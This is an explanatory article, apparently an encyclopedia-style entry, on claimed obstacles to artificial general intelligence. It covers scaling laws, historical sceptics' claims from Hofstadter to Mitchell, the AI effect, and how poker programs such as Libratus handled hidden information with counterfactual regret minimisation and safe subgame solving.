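# Roadblocks to artificial general intelligence: which claimed obstacles have fallen, how they fell, and which remain

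## What is a roadblock to artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, and much of the disagreement is about roadblocks. A roadblock is an ability that current methods cannot produce, however much computing power and data they use. The roadblocks researchers have claimed include playing strategy games with hidden information, common sense, causal reasoning and planning. If such a claim is right and AGI needs that ability, larger versions of today's systems will not produce AGI, and someone will have to invent a new method. If all the claims are wrong, larger versions may be enough.

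What counts as a roadblock to AGI depends on which abilities AGI requires, and people define the term differently. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or be imminent, with its model Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found that researchers disagreed widely about what that could mean. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks the first large language models already qualified because they were general, though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the whole internet first.

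*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures how close AI systems are to AGI by comparing them with a well-educated adult on ten abilities drawn from the psychology of intelligence testing, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Those totals are now out of date, but the breakdown still shows what a candidate roadblock looks like. Seven of the ten abilities improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard on the ground that human cognition is not general either.

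In this debate, a roadblock is a limit on what a system can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which sorts intelligence into ten faculties, likewise considers what a system accomplishes and not how it does so. A machine's alleged lack of real understanding is therefore a roadblock only if it makes the machine fail at some task.

### How the systems learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how wrong its output is (the loss), and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. "Current methods" here means neural networks that learn from data or from rewards.

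In imitation learning, the examples are records of what human players or experts did, and the network learns to predict their next move. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these records, because the system tries different actions, receives a reward for good outcomes, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system practises against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does.

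A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, in a stage developers call pretraining. Predicting text well takes a lot of knowledge. *Will scaling work?*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023), is a debate between an invented Believer and an invented Skeptic. The Believer argues that to predict how a passage from *The Selfish Gene* continues, a model needs to grasp the gene-centred view of evolution. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

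After pretraining, models go through a stage of reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage in which they learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. A reasoning model is a language model trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers.

Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, is a well-known one.

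Scaling means using more compute, more data and a larger network without otherwise changing the method. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a network with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations.

### Strict and practical roadblocks

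People use "roadblock" in two senses. In the strict sense, a roadblock is an ability that current methods cannot reach at any scale. In the practical sense, it is an ability they could reach, but only with more compute or data than anyone can obtain.

Patel's Skeptic makes both the practical and the strict claim. The practical claim is that a model good enough to write a scientific paper would need about 10³⁵ operations of training, which would take 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. The strict claim is that no amount of training would be enough, just as no amount of jet fuel will get an airplane to the moon. The Believer reasonably replies to the practical claim that if only data is missing, a bigger internet would have been enough to turn a few hundred lines of code into a human-level mind, and it would be odd if people couldn't find or make the data some other way. This reply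 doesn't address the strict claim, because it assumes that more data would be enough.

A low score today is not a roadblock in either sense. When MMLU came out in 2020, the older model GPT-2 scored 32.4%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. It would have been a mistake to conclude from GPT-2's result that the exams were impossible for AI rather than hard. To call something a roadblock, one needs a reason to think that scores will stop rising or that the resources needed to raise them will grow prohibitively.

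Shortages of chips, electricity or data differ from practical roadblocks. A shortage slows progress on every ability at once, and more factories or power stations relieve it. A practical roadblock concerns one ability that would take far more resources than the world could supply. The line between the two is a matter of degree, and it moves. Cheaper chips or more efficient training can bring an ability behind a practical roadblock within reach, but they have no effect on a strict roadblock.

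### What the scaling law predicts

Scaling is regular enough to have a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses to this equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss. For each token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text.
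- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Text is not fully predictable, even for an ideal predictor, and E should correspond to that leftover uncertainty.
- A/N^α is the penalty for having a network of limited size.
- B/D^β is the penalty for limited training. A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink.

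The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. About five sixths of the avoidable loss comes from too little data, and the rest from the network's limited size. The team then trained Chinchilla, which was a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times the data, using about the same compute. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher across a large range of tasks.

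Because the exponents are small, progress requires large increases in resources. Under a power law with exponent α, halving the penalty multiplies the resource required by 2^(1/α), as Zhao and Ren (2026) show in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. With Hoffmann's exponents, that means 7.7 times the parameters and 12 times the tokens, or about 90 times the compute. The curve also holds only over a finite range, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

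E sets a minimum for prediction error but does not limit what a model can do. Patel himself thinks a model that reached this minimum could automate most cognitive labour. The difficulty is that a smooth fall in L does not guarantee that any particular ability will appear along the way.

This is because L is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a million depends on adding three-digit numbers correctly. A model could go from always getting such sums wrong to always getting them right, and the average loss would change by only a few millionths. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to the weather, where single days are much harder to forecast than seasonal averages. One of their examples is three-digit addition, where GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right,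 a 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

Such jumps are not rare. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18. On the other 28, performance was flat or noisy, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or jumped suddenly. Flat performance therefore may not indicate a roadblock, because a jump may follow, but a falling loss doesn't guarantee that jump.

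### A slow climb and a floor

The formula's shape also explains why people can argue about a roadblock for years while looking at the same data. Two made-up tasks illustrate this. Let C be compute as a multiple of today's, so C = 1 now.

Task A: error = 0.20·C^(−0.3)

Task B: error = 0.05 + 0.15·C^(−0.3)

| Compute relative to today | Error on task A | Error on task B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
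| 10 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| about 22,000 | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| no limit | 0% | 5% |

If the job requires an error of 1%, task A is a slow climb that takes about 22,000 times today's compute. Task B is a strict roadblock, because no amount of compute can bring its error, now 20%, below 5%.

Suppose a researcher has only the first two measurements of task B, 20% and 12.5%, and assumes no floor. Those two points fit a pure power law exactly, with a smaller exponent of about 0.2. The researcher would conclude that task B is just a slower climb, which will reach 1% at something over two million times today's compute. At a hundred times today's compute, the mistaken curve predicts an error of 7.8% and the true figure is 8.8%. On a test of 500 questions, chance alone typically moves a score in that region by about 1.2 points, so the researcher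 still couldn't distinguish a roadblock from a slow climb.

Real scaling curves have this problem too. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to independent samples of training runs, with 128 runs at each of four small model sizes. The fitted curves agreed well near the data but gave wildly different estimates of the floor, and the team concluded that such estimates are not reliable until the curve begins to flatten. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the same set of losses yields an exponent of about 0.048 or about 0.074, depending on the assumed height of the floor. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving the floor out of the fit changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. These are all floors under prediction loss, which is about the smoothest quantity in the field. Error rates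 on individual abilities are messier, so the problem is presumably worse there.

Task A may still be a practical roadblock, because if a training run costs $100 million today, 22,000 times as much compute would cost $2.2 trillion. Whether task B is a roadblock at all depends on how much error the job tolerates. If an error of 10% is acceptable, about 39 times today's compute is enough. Claims about roadblocks often don't state the required standard, so people can disagree about whether a task is a roadblock and both be right.

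### Why "current methods" needs a date

The research group AI Impacts collected published arguments of this kind in 2019. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* takes current methods to be techniques that were already known in 2019 and involve no "qualitatively new ideas". The meaning of a sentence like "current methods cannot plan" changes from year to year because the methods keep changing.

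For example, Patel's Skeptic objected in December 2023 that no one had shown how to increase a language model's underlying abilities with reinforcement learning. Reasoning models arrived soon after. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. It is still debatable whether the training created new abilities or drew out latent ones, but a forecast based on pretraining loss alone would have missed the difference between the two models.

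The same pattern appears across many models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examines reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. It estimates that, with pretraining loss held fixed, their scores on the index still rose about half as fast as the best scores among such models (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were introduced.

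Even pretraining loss does not fall at a steady rate. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A plot of loss against date can't show how much of the change came from larger training runs and how much from better training recipes. But anyone who had treated the 2022–2025 trend as the pace of "current methods" would have been badly wrong within months.

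A claim about current methods refers to the methods in use when it was made. The same is true of survey answers. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up language models was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. A researcher could give that answer and still expect new methods to achieve AGI soon.

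### What would settle a claim

In principle, one clear demonstration of the ability is enough to refute a strict claim, if the system uses only methods that existed when the claim was made, plus more compute and data. If the system needed a new method, the claim may have been right about the old methods, but the ability is no longer an obstacle to AGI.

Confirming a strict claim is much harder, because failure at any finite scale is also consistent with slow improvement. The best measurements would show an error curve that flattens over several further tenfold increases in compute, in systems from more than one laboratory. An argument about mechanism, such as a proof that the training data lacks information the task requires, would strengthen the case considerably. The evidence for a practical claim is a cost estimate, which has the extrapolation problems that the two curves illustrate. Zhao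 and Ren point out that such forecasts become more uncertain the further they extend beyond the data.

Benchmark scores can suggest a roadblock that doesn't exist or hide one that does. Around 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so an honest score cannot go much above 93%, according to Understanding AI. GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025, and a plateau at that height reflects errors in the test rather than a limit of the models. MMLU can also make models look more capable than they are. Patel's Skeptic drew questions from it at random and found that most could be answered with a single search, which makes them a test of memory. A convincing refutation of a claimed roadblock therefore needs questions that the system could not have seen in training.

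It also helps if the person making the claim names the test and the passing score beforehand. Otherwise an advance is easy to explain away. Musser notes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machine and human after each advance, including those in chess and Go.

A roadblock can also fall without any progress. AI Impacts observes that one can dispute either that current methods lack an ability or that human-level AI requires it. The second objection is like pointing out that an airplane doesn't need to hover like a hummingbird to carry passengers.

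## Which abilities were said to be out of reach of current methods?

### Chess and Go

The early claims were about board games. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, speculated in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and preferred to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Davis had already called the prediction disproved in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Deep Blue lost an earlier match, because the program could by then beat almost anyone but couldn't say what checkmate is.

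Hofstadter accepted that a machine might beat everyone at chess, but he was wrong about what else such a machine would have to be able to do. Deep Blue's win therefore removed chess as a roadblock but gave little information about the other roadblocks.

Go looked harder for computers than chess. In The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn, and a Go player about 200. Looking 14 moves ahead, counting both sides, therefore means about 4 × 10²¹ lines of play in chess (35¹⁴) and about 1.6 × 10³² in Go (200¹⁴). Programs discard most lines early, but a machine as fast as Deep Blue would still have needed a year and a half for a single Go move. It would also have had no good way to tell who was ahead,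 because one stone can change who is winning a whole region of the board. Chess programs can add up the values of the pieces. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for Go and thought a program had to play like a person.

Twenty years later, in 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world champion, Ke Jie. It still used search but judged positions in a new way. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) credits both large-scale search and self-play, through which programs learned a value function (an estimate of how good a position is) that nobody had managed to write by hand. Fotland was right that search with the hand-written rules of 1997 would not be enough, but the remedy he had in mind, programming in more of what human players know, turned out to matter little.

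### Marcus's ten concerns

By 2018 the argument had moved to deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, set out ten concerns about it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argued that deep learning:

1. needs far more data than people do
2. learns shallow solutions that transfer poorly to new situations
3. has no natural way to represent hierarchy, such as a clause inside a sentence
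4. struggles with open-ended inference, where the text doesn't contain the answer
5. is not transparent enough
6. is hard to combine with existing knowledge, such as Newton's laws
7. cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation
8. presumes a largely stable world, which suits Go better than politics
9. gives answers that are often good but that nobody can fully trust
10. is difficult to engineer with.

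Poor transparency and difficult engineering are drawbacks rather than missing abilities, so they don't count as roadblocks. Nine of the ten headings include the words "thus far".

Most of the concerns come from the observation that neural networks do well near their training examples and badly far from them. In Marcus's simplest demonstration, from 1997, he trained small networks to output whatever binary number they received, using only even numbers for training. The networks then copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15 (1111), a network would answer 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the correct last digit was always 0 during training, and the networks kept producing 0. Adding more units or layers didn't help.

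He saw the same weakness in the systems of 2017. A program that had mastered the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Sixteen question-answering models averaged 75% on a reading test, but only 36% after researchers added distracting sentences to the passages.

Marcus wrote that with infinite data and computing power, "there might be little need for any other technique," so he was not describing a strict roadblock, at least in principle. He objected that data is never infinite, and he proposed supplementing deep learning, for example with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies rules to explicit variables. A program containing the line "output = input" passes the odd-number test immediately, because the rule works for any value.

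He made a stronger claim about common sense. He thought deep learning had little to offer on questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and that answering them would require "entirely different sorts of tools" alongside it. He also saw no progress towards open-ended inference in systems that learn by predicting the next frame of a video. That claim was risky because language models also learn by prediction.

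Marcus illustrated his point about causes with children's height and vocabulary. Taller children know more words, and a network fitted to data about children will pick up that correlation. But the fit doesn't show that both come from growing up, or that making a child taller wouldn't teach the child any words. Marcus noted that causality was central to other approaches to AI, such as the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and that deep learning researchers had mostly not studied it.

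Marcus wrote that deep learning often fails on cases far from its training examples and had no general solution to this yet. This was his main reason for thinking that AGI would need other kinds of solutions.

### Missing breakthroughs and common sense

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, thought that human-level AI was several breakthroughs away. In an interview about his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he named four things that machines still couldn't do:

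- understand human language in more than a superficial way
- manage their own thinking, so that they think about what is useful
- learn concepts cumulatively, using what they already know to learn more
- reason and plan over long time scales.

He considered planning the most important of these abilities. AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of motor control decisions. People cope by planning at many levels at once, from small movements of the steering wheel to a week's project or a career. Machines mostly could not create such levels for themselves.

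Russell didn't think this helped much in predicting dates. He pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the extraction of atomic energy on September 11, 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) called it "overly optimistic" to suppose that more data or computing power would be enough, because language systems had already processed thousands of times more text than any person reads but their understanding was still brittle. Yet he saw "no fundamental obstacles" to the breakthroughs he thought were needed. He also predicted that within a decade the field would swing back from end-to-end deep learning towards modular systems built on logic and probability, with deep learning connecting them to perception.

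Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that the main barrier was common sense. She meant the basic grasp of space, time, causes, objects and other people that infants have, and the ability to form abstractions and analogies. No one knew how to give machines common sense. She called it debatable whether more layers and more data would produce real understanding or something more fundamental was missing.

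Much of her paper explains why forecasters are overconfident. One error is to treat any narrow success as a first step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Another is to assume that what is hard for people is hard for machines, though charades may be much harder for a machine than Go. These are good reasons to distrust optimistic forecasts, but they don't identify anything that deep learning can't do.

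Twenty-five specialists interviewed anonymously in 2019 and early 2020 were divided along similar lines. They came from machine learning, neuroscience, philosophy and neighbouring fields, and together they named 40 limitations of deep learning. The pessimists thought that essential insights were missing and that scaling was infeasible or inefficient, which is closer to a practical claim than a strict one. The optimists thought that planning and reasoning might emerge from scale, or that some of what was missing wasn't essential to intelligence. Few on either side took a definitive stance.

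### The case for scale

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the history of the same field. He argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in what people knew about the problem. This helped until progress levelled off, and eventually more general methods that used far more computation overtook their systems. In the 1970s, for instance, statistical speech recognisers beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but the amount available looks roughly constant over a typical research project, so adding human knowledge seems like the only way to improve.

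Sutton directly disagrees with Marcus, who suggested looking to infants' innate notions of space, time and objects for mechanisms to build into machines. Sutton says researchers should stop trying to build in notions such as space and objects, because these are endlessly complex. He argues that they should build in only the methods that can discover such things, and names search and learning as the two that seem to scale without limit.

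Sutton's argument is weaker than it sounds. "Search and learning" could include methods not yet invented, and he did not say that scaling up the methods of 2019 would reach AGI. His four examples come from areas where data is plentiful or a machine can practise easily, whereas Marcus was worried about problems where data is scarce. Vision networks also kept some built-in knowledge in the form of convolution, a design that treats an object as the same wherever it appears in the image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Mitchell quotes, suspected that cheap computation had misled the field, because Moore's law "just kept feeding us" a feeling of progress.

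A year later, in response to GPT-3, Branwen (2020) argued in *The scaling hypothesis* that scaling alone might be enough, because neural networks generalise better and show new abilities as they absorb more data and compute. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once someone has found a network design that scales well, training ever larger versions on varied data is all that is needed to produce sophisticated behaviour, since such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the data at once.

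The proposed mechanism would explain the evidence about brittleness. A small network trained on a narrow set of problems can get by with memorised answers and superficial patterns. If the problems become hard and varied enough, those shortcuts stop working, and learning the general rule becomes the easier solution. On this view, the networks that turned 15 into 14 had learned a shortcut that worked on every training example, and training on some odd numbers would have removed it.

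A sceptic can rightly reply that the training data always leaves out something about the world. This may not settle much, because the important question is whether wide enough training makes the remaining failures rare and minor. If Branwen is right, brittleness should shrink as networks and their training data grow, but it should persist on unfamiliar problems at any network size if generalising beyond the training data is a strict roadblock.

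### What each claim committed its author to

Some lists of unsolved problems include tasks that no one called roadblocks. Grace (2016), for example, drafted a list of concrete tasks that AI couldn't do yet but might do before it surpassed humans at everything. The list included winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and beating the best players at the strategy game StarCraft with a human-like limit on moves per second. The table includes StarCraft for comparison.

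| Ability | Who named it | When | Test proposed | Kind of claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beating anyone at chess | Hofstadter | 1979 | Beating every human player | Requires general intelligence |
| Beating the best humans at Go | Hut | 1997 | Beating human players | Forecast of a hundred years or more |
| StarCraft at human speed | Grace | 2016 | Beating the best players with limited moves per second | Not done yet |
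| Transfer between tasks | Marcus | 2018 | Learning one shooter game improves play at a very different one | Deep learning needs additions |
| Open-ended inference and common sense | Marcus | 2018 | Answering open-ended questions about any video, text or podcast | Deep learning needs additions |
| Distinguishing causes from correlations | Marcus | 2018 | None specific | Deep learning needs additions |
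| Generalising beyond the training data | Marcus | 2018 | None specific | Deep learning needs additions |
| Language understanding, managing one's own thinking, cumulative learning, long-range planning | Russell, in getAbstract | About 2019 | None specific | New ideas needed |
| Humanlike common sense | Mitchell | 2021 | None specific | Left open whether scale is enough |

The best-known sceptics mostly made the weakest kind of claim, that deep learning needs additions or new ideas. A later success doesn't necessarily refute this, because the network may have gained the ability only after its developers attached a search procedure or invented a new kind of training. In that case, Marcus could fairly say that he had called for such changes.

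But the claim means nothing if any change counts as the missing ingredient. Marcus specifically wanted explicit variables and symbol manipulation, and Russell expected modular systems with well-defined representations. If new training methods produce an ability without those things, both men were right that the old methods fell short but wrong about what was missing.

The lack of tests is a bigger problem. Marcus proposed several, including whether a robot could assemble tents or IKEA shelves from instructions, but most of the other abilities listed have no agreed pass mark.

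### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. For example, *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* (The Spokesman-Review, 1996) quotes Hofstadter as saying, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." An article in Time applied the same reasoning to arithmetic: people need their minds to do sums, but when a calculator does them, we conclude that sums don't require a mind.

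In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the AI researcher Drew McDermott agreed with the many people rushing to deny that the machine was intelligent, but thought most of them had a bad reason. They objected that Deep Blue only searched "blindly" through millions of moves. McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that the firing of a single neuron looks just as blind. His own reason was that Deep Blue was too narrow, since it couldn't recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

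Sceptics accused of moving the goalposts can reasonably reply that the old test was a poor one. Mitchell makes this argument about language benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension", on which machines had already beaten people. Some of these tests allowed shortcuts, so a high score didn't establish that a system had the ability the test was named after.

This answer is fairer when critics can point to something the machine fails to do. The distracting sentences that cut reading scores from 75% to 36% are strong support, because they revealed a failure that the original test had missed. McDermott also pointed to things the machine could not do when he complained that it was narrow, but those who complained about "blind" search did not identify any such failure.

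After the 1996 match, the forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting audited. The philosopher John Searle, a skeptic of thinking machines, dismissed chess as mathematically trivial because both players have perfect information, unlike in football or war. By his reasoning, a harder game would be one in which players cannot see some of the important facts.

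## Why was hidden information hard for machines, and how did they win at poker?

Poker is such a game. Researchers mostly worked on heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form in which each player has two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. A good player has to bluff sometimes and judge when the opponent is bluffing.

### Why chess-style search fails

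A chess program looks several moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best one. This works because the value of a chess position doesn't depend on what the players might have done earlier.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus, use rock-paper-scissors to show how hidden information causes trouble for a program. Suppose one player chooses first, in secret, and then the other chooses. Against an opponent who picks each option a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors are all worth 0 on average. A program that looks one move ahead therefore rates them equally and may play rock every time. But those values are right only if the opponent never adapts, and an opponent who notices the pattern will switch to paper and win every round.

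If a poker player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents will learn to fold when that player bets. How to play any hand therefore depends on how the player would have played all the other hands they could have held.

A second difficulty is that a program can't solve one part of the game separately from the rest. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate this with a coin game. Ann sees how the coin lands, but Ben doesn't. She can then sell the coin or play. Selling earns her $0.50 on average if the coin landed heads and costs her $0.50 on average if it landed tails. If she plays, Ben guesses how it landed. She pays him $1 if he is right, and he pays her $1 if he is wrong.

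If Ben always guesses heads, Ann will sell when the coin is heads and play when it is tails, and she will average $0.75. If he always guesses tails, she can average $0.25. His best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75% of the time. Ann then does equally well by selling or playing, whichever way the coin lands, and she averages $0.

If the sale prices are swapped, so that tails is the lucky side, the guessing game keeps the same payoffs, but Ben should now guess heads 75% of the time. He can't work this out from the guessing game alone, because the answer depends on what Ann could have earned by selling, even though she didn't sell. By contrast, a chess program can ignore the branches that the players didn't take.

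### What counts as good play

Game theory has four terms for this problem:

- An **information set** is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart. Ben's contains two positions, heads and tails, and he must use the same strategy in both.
- A **mixed strategy** chooses among actions with fixed probabilities, such as Ben's 25% and 75%.
- A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.
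- The **exploitability** of a strategy is how much more it loses, on average, against the worst possible opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. Always guessing heads has an exploitability of $0.75, and Ben's best mix has an exploitability of zero.

Heads-up poker is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player wins exactly what the other loses. In such games, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players alternate seats. Poker researchers therefore tried to approximate an equilibrium instead of looking for an opponent's weaknesses.

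### Learning from regret

The regret for an action is how much more it would have earned than the action the player took. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives an example from rock-paper-scissors with $1 bets. You play rock, your opponent plays paper, and you lose $1. Paper would have drawn, which is $1 better, and scissors would have won, which is $2 better. Your regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors.

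Regret matching means choosing each action with probability proportional to its total regret so far, so you next play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose you play scissors and lose to rock. This round's regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors, which brings the totals to 1, 3 and 2, so your next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

The mix keeps changing, and an opponent who knew your method could exploit it. But if two copies of a program play each other this way, each copy's average mix over time approaches an equilibrium, which here means playing each option a third of the time.

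Poker involves a sequence of decisions, so it needs an extension of this idea. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced one in 2007, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). It keeps separate regrets for every information set and works as follows:

1. The program sets all regrets to zero and gives every action at an information set the same probability.
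2. It simulates hands against a copy of itself.
3. At each information set, it calculates what each action would have earned, including those it didn't take. It can do this because it knows both players' current strategies.
4. It subtracts what its current mix earns on average, and weights the difference by how likely chance and the opponent were to bring the game to that point.
5. It adds the result to the action's total regret and updates the mix by regret matching.
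6. After many repetitions, it outputs the average strategy, not the last one.

For an action a at information set I, the total regret is

R(I, a) = Σₜ wₜ(I) · [vₜ(I, a) − vₜ(I)]

Here t counts the repetitions, wₜ(I) is the weight from step 4, vₜ(I, a) is the expected winnings from action a, and vₜ(I) is the expected winnings from the current mix. The next probability of a is its total regret divided by the sum of the positive totals at I. Actions with negative totals get probability zero. If no total is positive, all actions become equally likely again.

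Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at each information set. The program can therefore reduce the regret at each information set independently, even though no part of the game can be solved alone. If both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching from their average strategy. The upper bound on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of repetitions, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

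The team tested CFR on limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. They grouped similar cards to cut the game from about 10¹⁸ states to 1.6 × 10¹², still a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. Four processors solved this simplified game in under 14 days.

### Libratus and safe subgame solving

No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for a program to visit even once. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes three methods Libratus used to handle this. It first used CFR to solve a simplified game that grouped similar bets and similar hands, which gave it a rough plan for the whole game, called the blueprint. From the third of the four betting rounds, it solved a more detailed version of the remaining game, called a subgame, during the hand. Overnight, it filled gaps in the blueprint by working out replies to bet sizes its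 opponents had often used.

Solving a subgame during play is risky, as the coin game shows. Suppose Ben's blueprint has Ann playing three quarters of the time when the coin is heads and half the time when it is tails. If she follows it, the coin is heads in 60% of the games she plays, so Ben's best response is to guess heads every time. But Ann doesn't have to follow the blueprint, and if she plays only when the coin is tails, Ben loses $0.75 a game on average. Brown and Sandholm call it unsafe to solve a subgame by assuming the opponent follows the blueprint.

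Safe subgame solving gives the opponent an extra option in the program's calculations. With each hand they might hold, the opponent can either enter the subgame or take the amount that hand was worth under the blueprint. If a new strategy is weak against some hand, the opponent will enter with that hand, so the program has to fix the weakness. The opponent then ends up no better off than under the blueprint, whatever they hold. Libratus used estimates of these amounts, which made its strategy less conservative but loosened the guarantee. If no estimate is off by more than Δ, its strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one it could have found for those subgames.

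Brown and Sandholm tested this on poker games small enough to measure exploitability exactly. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe subgame solving | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe subgame solving | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

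The unsafe method did best in one game, but in another it was almost ten times worse than not solving subgames at all. The safe method reduced exploitability at least fourfold in all three games.

Subgame solving also made a large difference in the full game. Using only its blueprint, Libratus lost to the best earlier program, Baby Tartanian8, by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15 thousandths. When it used subgame solving, it won by 63 thousandths, with a margin of error of 28.

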